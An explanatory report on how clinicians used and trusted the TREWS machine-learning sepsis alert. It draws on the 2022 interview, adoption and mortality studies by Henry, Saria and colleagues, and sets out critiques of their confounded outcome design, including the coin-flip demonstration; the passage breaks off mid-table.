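# How clinicians used and trusted the TREWS sepsis alert in the 2022 studies by Katharine Henry, Suchi Saria and colleagues

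## The TREWS alert and how hospitals introduced it, 2017 to 2019

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine learning system that scans hospital patients' electronic records and flags those who may have sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians warnings or advice about individual patients. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and Katharine Henry, then a graduate student there, published the first version of the algorithm in 2015. Five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system adopted TREWS between late 2017 and May 2019.

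Three papers from July 2022 report on the alert. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one of the five hospitals for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Henry, Adams and colleagues tracked how clinicians at all five responded to 31,591 alerts, and how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics, for *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*. Roy Adams and colleagues studied patient outcomes in the third paper. Much of the information below about the alert itself comes from *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, an earlier version of the tracking study posted in 2021.

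### Why sepsis is urgent and hard to spot

Almost any infection can lead to sepsis, though most cases start in the lungs, gut, skin or urinary tract. At least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year, according to the CDC's *About Sepsis* page, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice care. One in three adults who die in American hospitals had sepsis during their stay.

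Treatment consists mainly of antibiotics and measures to keep blood flowing to the organs, and doctors want to start both early. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the current international guidance from the Society of Critical Care Medicine and its partners, call for antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition, when sepsis is probable or definite. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the guidelines suggest a quick investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if concern about infection persists. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence behind these deadlines as very low. The case for a system like TREWS depends on saving hours. Almost everyone agrees that septic patients should get antibiotics soon, but how much a given hour matters is much less certain.

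Doctors cannot give antibiotics to everyone who looks unwell. The drugs can cause side effects ranging from a rash to life-threatening allergic reactions and a serious bowel infection, *C. difficile*, and every use helps bacteria develop resistance. No laboratory test can reliably identify the patients who have sepsis, and the guidelines warn against ruling it in or out on any single test. The outward signs are a fast pulse, fever, confusion and shortness of breath, which are also common in many other illnesses. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022), Saria says this overlap is why clinicians miss sepsis so easily.

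### The pop-up that came before

The hospital in the interview study already had a sepsis alert, which ran on a fixed rule in Epic, its electronic record software. A box popped up on the clinician's screen whenever a patient had at least two of four standard signs of systemic inflammation (fever, rapid heartbeat, rapid breathing and a high white blood cell count) and at least one sign of organ dysfunction from a federal checklist for sepsis care.

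Such a rule flags many people who do not have sepsis. Henry, who helped develop TREWS, estimated in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Early-Warning Algorithm Targeting Sepsis Deployed at Johns Hopkins* (2019) that about 1 in 10 alerts of this kind is correct, compared with 1 in 2 or 3 for TREWS. Nobody could check her estimate at the interview hospital because the records of the old alerts were missing. In the interview paper, Henry and colleagues instead cite research from other hospitals, where fewer than 20% of the patients flagged by similar criteria had sepsis. This is compatible with Henry's figure of 1 in 10, which counts alerts rather than patients. Repeated false alerts for the same patient lower the share of alerts that are correct more than the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

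The repetition is also what staff complained about. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it asked for another lactate test, a blood test used in assessing sepsis, each time the physician opened the patient's chart. It did so even after the provider had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. ("Provider" here means a physician or an advanced practice provider, someone who can diagnose and order treatment; "clinician" takes in nurses as well.)

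The 2026 guidelines still list the inflammation signs among the acceptable screening tools and recommend them over a shorter score, qSOFA. A crude screen can work well for deciding which patients to examine more closely, but it is a much weaker reason to interrupt a busy doctor several times about the same patient.

Henry and colleagues write in the interview paper that most alert systems either report that clinicians respond to only 6–45% of alerts or need dedicated staff to handle them. This report later compares TREWS with that range. One source for the range, Khan, Richardson and colleagues' *Improving Provider Adoption With Adaptive Clinical Decision Support Surveillance* (2019), concerns a tool unrelated to sepsis, which helps emergency doctors judge the risk of a blood clot in the lung. At first doctors completed it 6.5% of the time at one hospital and 14.7% at the other. They told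 the team that the tool kept appearing when they ordered chest scans for unrelated reasons. After the team removed that trigger and made a few other changes, completion rose to 29.3% and 42.6%. Another source, Mann and colleagues' *Adaptive design of a clinical decision support tool* (2019), concerns a tool meant to reduce antibiotic prescriptions in outpatient clinics, which clinicians used much less than its designers had hoped.

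The 6–45% range covers quite different tools, so a higher response rate for TREWS does not show that it did better than comparable sepsis alerts. The range is still a reasonable rough picture of the field. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 studies and found that clinicians used such systems 34.2% of the time. In another 388 trials that otherwise met their criteria, the investigators had not reported how often anyone used the system.

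### From patient records to a risk score

The developers trained TREWS on five years of past records from three hospitals. It uses data that hospitals routinely collect: laboratory results, vital signs, notes, procedures, medical history and medications. The developers left antibiotics out of the medication history, presumably because an antibiotic order shows that a clinician already suspects an infection, and a model that relied on such orders would mostly flag cases clinicians already suspected.

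With a fixed rule, a person chooses the measurements and cut-offs in advance. TREWS instead learns from past patients' data which combinations of measurements, and changes in them over time, went with sepsis. It gives each current patient a single risk score, which the software updates as new results arrive. Two features of the method affect false alarms. Sepsis varies between patients, so the model looks for several distinct patterns of it. The model also takes account of other conditions that could explain the same signs. Failing kidneys, for example, produce abnormal results even without an infection, and a rule that only checks cut-offs cannot distinguish the two cases.

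TREWS issues an alert when a patient's score crosses a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the patients with sepsis (higher sensitivity), but more of the patients it flags turn out not to have it (lower precision). Before TREWS started at each hospital, the team ran the model over that hospital's historical records and set the threshold at the level that would have caught 80% of past sepsis cases. The team used the same model at every hospital and changed only the threshold. In effect, they accepted in advance that the system would miss about one case in five and that the number of false alarms would vary by hospital. At the interview hospital, the system also held each alert back until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, a requirement the team added after feedback from providers.

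### One alert from start to finish

When a patient's latest results push the score over the threshold, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list, within the ordinary record software. No box covers the screen, no pager goes off, and the clinician can carry on with other work without acknowledging the alert.

Clicking the icon opens the TREWS page in the patient's chart. The page lists the measurements that went into the score, with stars beside the most important ones, and gives the estimated probabilities of sepsis and of death. It also shows which sepsis treatments the patient has already had. The page has a nursing assessment, a provider evaluation and a treatment section. Everyone can see all three, but what a person can do on the page depends on their job.

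Nurses can screen an alert first and pass it up to a provider if they see signs of a new or worsening infection, or a change in the patient's mental state. The provider can then *confirm* the alert to record that the patient has sepsis, *dismiss* it to record that the patient does not, or *pause* it until more information is available, since it is often too early to tell. After confirming the alert, the provider can order what the patient needs, such as blood cultures and antibiotics, in the treatment section, where only providers can place orders. The page tracks what is still outstanding.

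The page prompts clinicians to enter an evaluation but does not require one. Henry and colleagues explain in the 2021 preprint that they chose this passive design to limit interruptions and alert fatigue, in which people who get too many warnings stop paying attention to any of them. However, a doctor can overlook a silent icon far more easily than a box in the middle of the screen.

Clinicians did not have to answer the alerts, so the 89% that they eventually evaluated reflect voluntary responses. A mandatory pop-up would also have collected answers from people who only wanted to close it. If a doctor noticed the icon, examined the patient and ordered antibiotics without opening the TREWS page, the log would show no response, yet even a quick dismissal with little thought counts as one. The preprint treats opening the page and answering, agreeing with the alert, and treating the patient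 as separate acts.

### The rollout

The first hospital was a 285-bed community hospital without a teaching programme. The interview paper doesn't name it, but the dates and the authors' affiliations point to Howard County General Hospital in Columbia, Maryland.

At each site, the software first ran in the background while the technical team monitored how many alerts it raised among different groups of patients. Meanwhile, hospital clinicians and members of the development team met with staff to explain how the team had built and validated the system, what information it drew on and how to use the page. They also looked for clinical champions, colleagues who would advocate for the system on their own wards.

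The first hospital then piloted TREWS in its emergency department alone, starting in November 2017. For about four months, the team checked that everything worked and refined both the model and the workflow. In March 2018 the hospital extended the alert to all its inpatient units, including intensive care. It also switched off the old pop-up once TREWS was in place. After the rollout, the developers kept coming to staff meetings, met individual clinicians who asked for help, and added a feedback button to the software so that users could question its behaviour. The technical and clinical teams received weekly emails showing how many alerts each unit was getting and what staff were doing with them.

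The algorithm's effect is hard to isolate because staff at the first hospital got a more precise alert, a less intrusive interface and a development team on call within a few months, and also lost an alert they disliked. If they responded well, any of these changes could be the reason.

The other four hospitals followed in stages. The tracking study takes in each hospital's alerts only from the point when all its units had the system, which gives these starting dates:

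| Hospital | Start of tracking data |
|---|---|
| Howard County General Hospital | April 1, 2018 |
| Suburban Hospital | October 1, 2018 |
| Bayview Medical Center | February 1, 2019 |
| Johns Hopkins Hospital | April 1, 2019 |
| Sibley Memorial Hospital | May 1, 2019 |

Three of the five hospitals are community hospitals and two are academic centres, so TREWS was used with a fair mix of patients and working habits. But all five belong to the health system of the university that developed TREWS.

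### Who stands to gain

Saria founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, in 2016 after losing a nephew to sepsis, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Warning! Sepsis Ahead*. The company ran the deployment at all five hospitals. Saria and Johns Hopkins University both hold equity in it. Under the university's licence agreement with the company, Henry, Saria and the university are all entitled to a share of the revenue.

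The authors disclose these interests in the 2021 preprint, and the university reviewed and approved the arrangement under its conflict of interest policies. Several of the paper's authors also helped to install the system whose adoption they were measuring. This is common in the field. Kouri and colleagues found that 48 of the 55 studies they examined had developers among their authors. The people who chose what would count as adoption, and which patients to compare, therefore had a stake in the results. Those choices deserve closer scrutiny than they would in a study by outsiders, though the authors' involvement is not evidence that any of the numbers are wrong.

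## What twenty clinicians said about working with the alert, 2018 to 2019

When the interviews began in October 2018, the emergency department at the first hospital had been using TREWS for 11 months and the wards for about six. Henry and colleagues wanted to find out what role clinicians gave the system in urgent care and what made them trust or distrust it. Earlier research had suggested that doctors might distrust a calculation nobody could explain to them and resent software that offered a rival diagnosis.

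### The interviews and the coding

The team interviewed 13 physicians (four from the emergency department, four from critical care and five from general wards) and seven nurses (three from the emergency department and four from critical care). All of them had used TREWS for at least six months. Two graduate research assistants conducted the semi-structured interviews at the hospital, working from a list of open questions but free to follow up on the answers. They asked, for example, how the clinicians would describe TREWS to a coworker who had never used it, and what information they considered when evaluating an alert. The interviews ran until April 2019, and the team stopped when new interviews no longer produced new themes.

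The team analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from the material instead of testing one they chose beforehand. Three coders read all the transcripts and labelled passages by topic. They then compared their labels, agreed on definitions and recorded these in a shared codebook, which they kept revising as they read. Next they grouped related labels, putting "trust based on experience" and "trust based on peer recommendations", for example, under "Trust in AI". They drew four themes from the groups most relevant to the use of machine learning.

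The coders discussed any passage they disagreed about until they reached a consensus. They did not calculate an inter-rater statistic, which would have shown how often they agreed before discussion. Grounded theory studies often omit this statistic, but without it or the transcripts, which are confidential, readers cannot check how consistent the coding was. The paper also mostly reports that "many" or "several" clinicians held a view, without a count. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the kinds of reasons clinicians had, but not of how common each reason was.

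The sample probably over-represents clinicians who liked the system. The team chose from clinicians who answered its request and were available, and anyone who had given up on TREWS had less reason to volunteer. The interviewers belonged to the research team and knew the system, so some clinicians may have softened their criticism. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the warm reception may not be typical and describe their conclusions as provisional theories from one hospital.

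### A better alert that few could explain

All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS to the old pop-up, but they disliked the pop-up so much that this is only weak evidence that they thought highly of TREWS. They found TREWS more reliable than the pop-up and its information more timely.

Few of the clinicians knew why TREWS did better. Most called it more "sophisticated" but could not say how its logic differed from a fixed rule, and they often attributed the improvement to the larger number of measurements. Others believed that TREWS checked whether each measurement had passed a cut-off, as the old alert did. TREWS actually learns combinations of measurements from past patients, but they used it despite the misunderstanding.

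### What "partner" meant

Henry and colleagues describe clinicians' work with TREWS as human–machine teaming, in which the person and the system each contribute what they do best and the person makes the decision. In practice, the clinicians gave TREWS a fairly modest role.

The physicians said an alert might "make you think of [an] alternative diagnosis", but they distinguished this from "swaying" or "influencing" them. If they disagreed with the system, whether or not it had flagged sepsis, they said they would follow their own judgement. The distinction makes sense as a statement about responsibility, but it is less convincing as a description of cause and effect, because a doctor who considers sepsis only after seeing an alert has been influenced by it, as the alert is meant to do.

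The clinicians also believed they had information the system lacked. Several mentioned visible cues and other things they learned by being with the patient. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," one emergency physician said. TREWS works from the electronic record, so anything not entered there cannot affect the score.

The clinicians most valued TREWS for helping them direct their attention. They felt "bombarded with clinical information", and nurses and physicians described the system as a "second pair of eyes" that could point out a patient or pick up a change. One physician praised "anything that helps cognitive unloading". TREWS also reminded staff of treatment steps with deadlines and helped care teams coordinate. In the emergency department, it helped staff decide whom to see next. A nurse there said staff tried to get flagged patients to a provider "a little bit quicker",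 or to start some of the work at triage, the first assessment on arrival.

The software can help in these ways without being a better diagnostician than the doctor, which may be why the clinicians did not feel threatened by it. A tired doctor with too many patients can benefit from a reminder to look at one of them, even if the doctor would judge that patient better than the software.

The idea of teaming came partly from outside the interviews. The US National Science Foundation's summary of a $1.5 million grant, with a budget starting in January 2019, already describes a project on "human-machine teaming in medical decision making". SRI's *Panel 3* (2022), a set of slides on health projects, names Saria as one of the project's two leaders. The clinicians' accounts fit the term, but researchers without an interest in teaming might have read the same transcripts and described the alert as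 a well-designed reminder.

### Where trust came from

The clinicians learned what to expect from TREWS mainly by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients. This is a sensible way to judge a tool, but it is a better guide to precision than to sensitivity. Clinicians see false alarms on the screen, but they learn that the system missed a patient only if someone later diagnoses sepsis and checks whether there was an alert.

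Many clinicians also relied on other people's judgement. Some used TREWS because a colleague or department head had recommended it, and others because they had read how the team developed and tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build the system and which to validate it, and "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". A colleague's recommendation is weaker evidence than that kind of information, particularly because the rollout team had looked for clinicians to champion the system.

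Contact with the developers was the other source of trust. Clinicians could ask about design choices at training sessions and have the interface and the alert's sensitivity adjusted to their setting. One clinician wanted to understand the designers' motives because using the tool meant "applying the judgment of the creators". Henry and colleagues note that such involvement is unusual for decision support and may have made staff more receptive. Staff at a hospital that buys the software without the same access to its developers might be less receptive.

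### The starred measurements and the case for explanations

Interpretability here means a clinician's ability to understand the calculation behind a particular alert. Henry and colleagues had expected a lack of it to be a barrier, but the clinicians said it was not. None fully understood the machine learning. Some were curious, but they did not think that knowing the system's logic in an individual case would change what they did. One physician said it was "more than enough" to know that TREWS was a machine learning tool that "does data mining".

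TREWS did offer a partial explanation, in the stars beside the most important measurements on the alert page. To award them, the software took one measurement at a time, replaced the patient's value with the population mean and calculated the risk again:

importance of a measurement = size of the change in predicted risk when the population mean replaces the patient's value

In an invented example, a patient's predicted risk is 60%. Replacing the patient's lactate with an average value lowers the predicted risk to 35%, while replacing the temperature lowers it only to 58%. Lactate would rank far above temperature and would be more likely to get a star. Clinicians saw only the stars, not the ranking or the size of the changes.

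This simple method has some weaknesses. Because it ranks measurements by the size of the change, a value that lowered the estimated risk could get a star, as could one that raised it. It also tests measurements one at a time, so if two carry much the same information, replacing either may barely change the estimate, and both can look unimportant even though together they affect it a lot. Finally, a star marks what changed the model's estimate, which may not be what is making the patient ill.

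Busy clinicians made little use of such features. Henry and colleagues attribute this to competing demands on the clinicians' time, and cite an earlier study in which primary care doctors also lacked time to engage with a system's recommendations in detail. They suggest building trust outside patient care instead, through training, technical support and conversations with colleagues.

The tracking study, by contrast, suggests that showing the context of an alert, so that TREWS did not look like a "black box", may have raised adoption. The two views are compatible, because a doctor can see an abnormal kidney result on the list and go to check on the patient without understanding how the model weighed that result. But the suggestion is a guess, as the study did not compare TREWS with a version that lacked the list.

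For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that predicts when patients will deteriorate. They conclude that explanations matter most for initial trust and less as users gain experience. If so, the TREWS interviews took place too late to cover the period when explanations would have helped most. However, none of the 14 used an AI-driven support tool at work, and the tool they were shown was a desktop prototype. Rahman and colleagues recorded what these clinicians expected to happen over time but did not follow them as they gained experience.

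HIV clinicians placed more weight on explanations. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 of them a mock-up of a tool for predicting whether a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus. The clinicians saw explanations as critical for turning a prediction into action. The mock-up showed fixed examples with no model running behind them, so this too is evidence about expectations. The task also differed from sepsis detection, because the underlying model predicts what will happen over the next four months, which no examination today can confirm. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient right away.

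People may also not notice how an explanation affects them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which the type of explanation changed how much radiologists relied on AI advice, largely without their being aware of it. More reliance is not always an improvement. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation has been shown to change the weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. The TREWS clinicians' reported indifference to the calculation is believable, but it is weak evidence that the stars had no effect on them, and even weaker evidence that hospitals can do without explanations.

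### Why the alert waited

After early feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team, the developers set TREWS to alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Developers of warning systems usually try to identify patients as early as possible.

The physicians wanted to confirm an alert by examining the patient, and the guidelines they followed tied treatment to specific signs. If an alert arrives before any of those signs, the doctor finds nothing to confirm it and may reasonably dismiss it. Even if the patient develops sepsis the next day, the doctor could not have known the alert was right. After several such alerts, the doctor may stop checking them. Henry and colleagues think the delay probably helped the clinicians accept TREWS, though they did not test a version without it.

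Sepsis damages organs by definition, so an alert that requires organ dysfunction may come after some harm has begun. It can still be useful, because an abnormal result may sit in the record for hours before anyone connects it with an infection. An alert can therefore come before a doctor suspects sepsis but after the first measurable signs. This distinction also matters for more recent descriptions of TREWS. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a system that flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it. Saria, quoted in Kohli's *FDA approves early warning system for sepsis* (2026), argues that "pre-suspicion screening is what creates lead time".

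The interviewers asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms were apparent. Some wanted evidence from clinical trials. Others said they would have to dismiss an alert themselves and later find out that the patient had sepsis.

### Worries about regulators and lost skill

Several clinicians feared that regulators might use systems like TREWS to standardise care, even when the bedside doctor disagreed with the alert. They worried that this would lead to over-treatment, especially when an alert came before any clinician had recognised sepsis.

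Regulators already standardise much of sepsis care. Since 2015, Medicare, the federal insurance programme, has measured hospitals on a checklist called SEP-1. Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) explains that a hospital gets credit for a patient only if staff complete every required step, such as repeating a lactate test when the first result is high. At the time of the interviews, hospitals only had to report their results, but Medicare later planned to tie payment to performance from fiscal year 2026. SEP-1 shows why doctors could imagine a rule requiring them to follow a machine learning alert, though it contains no such requirement itself.

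Several clinicians also feared over-reliance, or following a system's output when their own assessment should have overruled it. They thought this could erode their skills over time. One, who said "I've seen it happen," expected many colleagues to let a tool "tell them what to do" instead of examining the patient themselves.

This is hard to reconcile with the physicians' statement that alerts did not sway them. If many clinicians defer to such tools, some of those who say they don't are probably mistaken. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians voiced scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. Researchers cannot tell from interviews alone how often that happened with TREWS.

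Later research on whether doctors lose skill by using AI comes mostly from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using it routinely and 22.4% afterwards. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with the software. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before that period and 27.2% after it, and the less experienced showed no significant change either. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the final phase, so the trial does not rule out a modest loss.

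Neither result applies directly to sepsis, because a doctor performing a colonoscopy searches the whole time, with or without the software. With TREWS, the skill most at risk is noticing a septic patient when no icon has appeared, and the developers set the threshold expecting to miss about one case in five.

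## Who responded to the alerts, and the dispute over whether responding helped patients, 2018 to 2022

For the tracking study, Henry and colleagues used the software's logs to measure how often clinicians acted on an alert, which interviews could not show. They analysed logs from all five hospitals, from each one's start date to the end of March 2020. The detailed figures here come from the 2021 preprint, which has the same headline results as the version *Nature Medicine* published a year later.

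### How many alerts got an answer

TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised an alert during 31,591 of them (6.7%). The team later identified sepsis cases by applying fixed criteria to the records. Patients had to have signs of a suspected infection, such as a clinician's orders, and organ dysfunction within 48 hours of each other. The criteria also accounted for other illnesses that could explain the same findings. TREWS had flagged 8,033 of the 9,805 cases identified this way, a sensitivity of 82%, close to the developers' target of 80%.

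Altogether, 1,965 providers entered at least one evaluation. They eventually answered 89% of the alerts, though not always quickly:

| Time since the alert | Share of all alerts evaluated | Share of alerts on patients with sepsis evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 53% | 54% |
| Within 3 hours | 73% | 74% |
| Within 6 hours | 79% | 81% |
| Ever | 89% | 95% |

Even the one-hour figure is above the 6–45% that Henry and colleagues give as the usual range for alert systems. The 89% figure has no time limit, and an answer entered the next day is of little use to a patient with sepsis, so the three-hour figure, 73%, is a better measure of useful responses. Henry and colleagues count an evaluation as timely if the provider entered it within three hours, to match the treatment window in Medicare's sepsis checklist.

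Henry and colleagues describe the precision of TREWS as high because providers confirmed more than one in three of the alerts they evaluated. But only 8,033 of the 31,591 flagged patients, about one in four, had sepsis by the study's own criteria. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of precision, because the study applied the same criteria to every patient.

The preprint also compares TREWS with a widely used sepsis model that had a precision of 2.4%, but that figure is for alerts within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. Popular Science's *Sepsis sneaks up on thousands Americans every year* reports that 88% of the same model's positives were false, which would make its precision about 12%. By that figure, TREWS is still more precise, but its lead is closer to twofold than to the tenfold or more that the preprint's comparison suggests. TREWS also detected 82% of sepsis cases, compared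 with the other model's 33%.

### What the adoption figure leaves out

A dismissal counts as adoption, so the 89% does not show how often providers agreed with TREWS. They confirmed 10,644 of the 28,243 alerts they evaluated, or 38%. Comparing their answers with the later classification gives two more figures:

- 10,644 confirmed alerts − 5,388 on patients with sepsis = 5,256 confirmed alerts on patients not classed as having sepsis (49% of confirmations)
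- 7,603 evaluated alerts on patients with sepsis − 5,388 confirmed = 2,215 that providers did not confirm (29%)

The 49% and the 29% are not simply rates of false and missed diagnoses, because the provider records whether the patient has sepsis at that moment, while the criteria cover the whole stay. A doctor who dismisses an alert on Monday can be right even if the patient develops sepsis on Wednesday. Confirming an alert may also be sensible when the doctor strongly suspects sepsis, even if later tests do not support the diagnosis. The criteria can also be wrong. Researchers disagree about how to identify sepsis from records, and Henry and colleagues accept that some of the patients they counted as having sepsis may have had a condition that resembles it.

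The 5,256 confirmations still matter, because a provider who confirms sepsis is likely to order antibiotics. Nobody knows how many of those patients received antibiotics they did not need. Henry and colleagues measured the time saved for patients with sepsis, but they write that they had no way to measure over-prescription and left it to future work. Cyrus Shariat, an intensive care physician in California, told Popular Science that the false alarms might also lead to overtreatment with fluids, which can build up in the lungs.

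### Who answered in time

To see what influenced the responses, the team looked at 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Providers evaluated the alerts for 3,035 of these patients (80%) within three hours. The team reported each factor's influence as a risk ratio, adjusted for the other factors. A ratio of 1.22 means that a timely evaluation was 22% more likely with the factor than without it. For example, if the rate of timely evaluation were 70% without the factor, it would be about 85% with it.

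The largest ratios for timely evaluation, both 1.22, were for providers who worked in the emergency department and providers who had evaluated another TREWS alert in the previous 30 days. All other factors made much less difference. Timely evaluations were slightly more likely for patients over 70 (1.06) and for alerts between 7am and 3pm (1.03). They were slightly less likely when the unit had received many alerts in the past day (0.94), which is consistent with alert fatigue.

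Henry and colleagues interpret these results with three concepts from research on automation. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general readiness to rely on new tools. *Learned trust* comes from experience with a particular system. *Situational trust* depends on the setting, including workload and how uncertain the task is. Doctors who had recently answered an alert may have already liked new tools, or they may have found the earlier alerts useful. Emergency staff saw most of the first alerts, so they had more chances to learn from them. Compared with ward staff, they also knew less about each patient, worked under a stricter sepsis protocol and used the record software more continuously.

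The data cannot separate these explanations, and some of them have little to do with trust. For example, a doctor who looks at the patient list all day is more likely to notice a silent icon, whatever they think of it. Henry and colleagues suggest letting staff practise with TREWS in simulations. This should raise low response rates if experience makes people respond more, but not if the frequent users were the keenest to begin with.

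### Which septic patients' alerts providers dismissed

The team's analysis of dismissals required stronger evidence of sepsis, either at least four consecutive days of antibiotics or antibiotics until the patient died, entered hospice care or moved to another hospital. Providers dismissed the alerts for 712 (29%) of the 2,463 patients who met this standard and had a timely evaluation.

| Factor | Adjusted risk ratio for dismissal |
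|---|---|
| High acute severity | 1.46 |
| Typical symptoms missing | 1.28 |
| Alert between 3pm and 11pm | 1.20 |
| Alert between 11pm and 7am | 1.19 |
| Patient over 70 | 0.69 |
| Provider recently evaluated another alert | 0.66 |
| Emergency department provider | 0.47 |

"Typical symptoms missing" means the patient had at most one of three signs: a high lactate, an abnormal white cell count and an abnormal temperature. The ratio of 0.69 for patients over 70 means providers dismissed alerts on these patients less often than alerts on younger patients.

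Some of this behaviour is reasonable. In a very ill patient, an abnormal result has many possible explanations besides sepsis, and a patient with a normal temperature and white cell count does not look infected. But an alert could help most with these patients, because doctors can usually recognise a typical case without one.

Henry and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads explain the evening and night results, because dismissing an alert may seem quicker than completing the evaluation and its paperwork. They measured how busy a unit was by the number of recent admissions, which was not associated with dismissal (0.98). This counts somewhat against their explanation, although recent admissions don't capture the patients who have accumulated in an emergency department since the morning.

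### Earlier antibiotics

Among the same 3,775 patients, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.12 hours shorter when a provider evaluated the alert within three hours than when nobody did. It was 1.85 hours shorter when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours than when providers dismissed it, answered late or never answered. Both figures are adjusted for differences in patients, providers and units.

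News reports used the 1.85-hour figure, but it is the harder of the two to credit to TREWS. Providers who confirm an alert think the patient has sepsis and so order antibiotics, while those who dismiss it think the patient doesn't. Some of the 1.85 hours therefore reflects whether providers had recognised sepsis, and that part of the difference would exist without any software.

The 1.12-hour figure has less of this problem because it groups dismissals with confirmations, but it still does not isolate the effect of the alert. A doctor who already has the patient's chart open can more easily both answer the alert and order antibiotics. The preprint concludes that TREWS had a "significant impact" on time to antibiotics, which is a stronger claim than this comparison can support.

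### Fewer deaths among patients with confirmed alerts

In their outcome study, Roy Adams and colleagues made a similar comparison of deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Providers confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of these patients and did not for the other 2,657. After adjustment for severity and other differences, mortality in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower in the confirmed group. The relative difference was about 18%, though the paper's abstract and main text give slightly different figures. Together, the absolute and relative differences imply roughly 15 deaths per 100 patients in the confirmed group, compared with 18 in the other.

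Every patient in both groups had TREWS. Shariat objected in Popular Science that the researchers had shown only that the alert was "more effective if someone responds to it". A randomised trial, with TREWS switched on for half the patients, would have given stronger evidence. Saria answered that patient safety concerns would have made randomisation difficult. Shariat agreed, but said the lack of randomisation still made the data less rigorous.

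The main worry is confounding, where something else leads both to a prompt confirmation and to survival. For example, providers were more likely to dismiss alerts on severely ill patients, who are also more likely to die. The researchers had severity scores, so they could adjust for this. An overstretched team could also neglect the alert and give worse care. Roy Adams told Freethink, in *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, that such environmental factors had a minimal effect on providers' responses. His claim is fair for whether providers answered an alert, but less so for whether they dismissed it, because they dismissed alerts about 20% more often in the evening and at night.

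Much of the coverage treated the association as an effect. The university's press release, which Medical Xpress (2022) carried, said patients were 20% less likely to die because of the system. Scientific American's headline, *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, made the same claim. A later article, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, described the study as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

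### A mortality gap from coin flips

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues made the most detailed objection in August 2022, in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*. They argued that normal care already under way could explain the result. A doctor who suspects sepsis before the icon appears will probably both confirm the alert and treat the patient quickly, and the benefit of that prompt care would be attributed to TREWS. They thought this especially likely because TREWS withheld alerts until a patient showed organ dysfunction, when clinicians might already have been investigating.

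To demonstrate the problem, they invented a useless alert and applied it to past records of more than 660,000 emergency department visits in two health systems:

1. Starting from the patient's first assessment, a computer flipped a fair coin repeatedly and placed an "alert" at the first head. No clinician ever saw it.
2. The computer checked whether the patient had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L at that moment. It assigned 60% of the patients who did to a "study arm", which stood for prompt confirmation. Everyone else went into the "control arm", including all patients without a lactate result.
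3. The team kept only patients with sepsis who received their first antibiotic within 24 hours after the random alert, as in the outcome study.
4. They compared the two arms.

In one health system, 3.3% of the study arm died, against 6.4% of the control arm. In the other, the figures were 3.6% and 5.1%. The study arm also received antibiotics sooner, after a median of 2.2 hours against 4.6 in the first system and 1.7 against 3.3 in the second. The gap in deaths remained after adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses, lactate level and severity, but disappeared after adjusting for whether anyone had measured the patient's lactate.

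The random alert could not have saved anyone. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so the second step sorted patients largely by whether a doctor was already suspicious. This convincingly shows that the design of the outcome study can make a worthless alert look life-saving, and that the usual adjustments can fail to correct the error. It does not show that this happened with TREWS. Nemati and colleagues chose how strongly the lactate result determined a patient's arm, and they made the link so strong that every patient in their study arm had a lactate result.

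They also suggest that septic patients whom TREWS never flagged could serve as the control group, and note that those patients died less often than the ones with confirmed alerts. This point is less persuasive, because patients whose scores never crossed the threshold were probably less ill.

### The reply from the TREWS team

Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, responded in September. They argued that doctors would ignore an alert that fired at random, so the model was unrealistic. This is true but partly beside the point, because the objection requires only that doctors who already suspect sepsis are likelier to confirm. The more useful part of the reply is a count of what clinicians had ordered in the 24 hours before the alert:

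| Order before the alert | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
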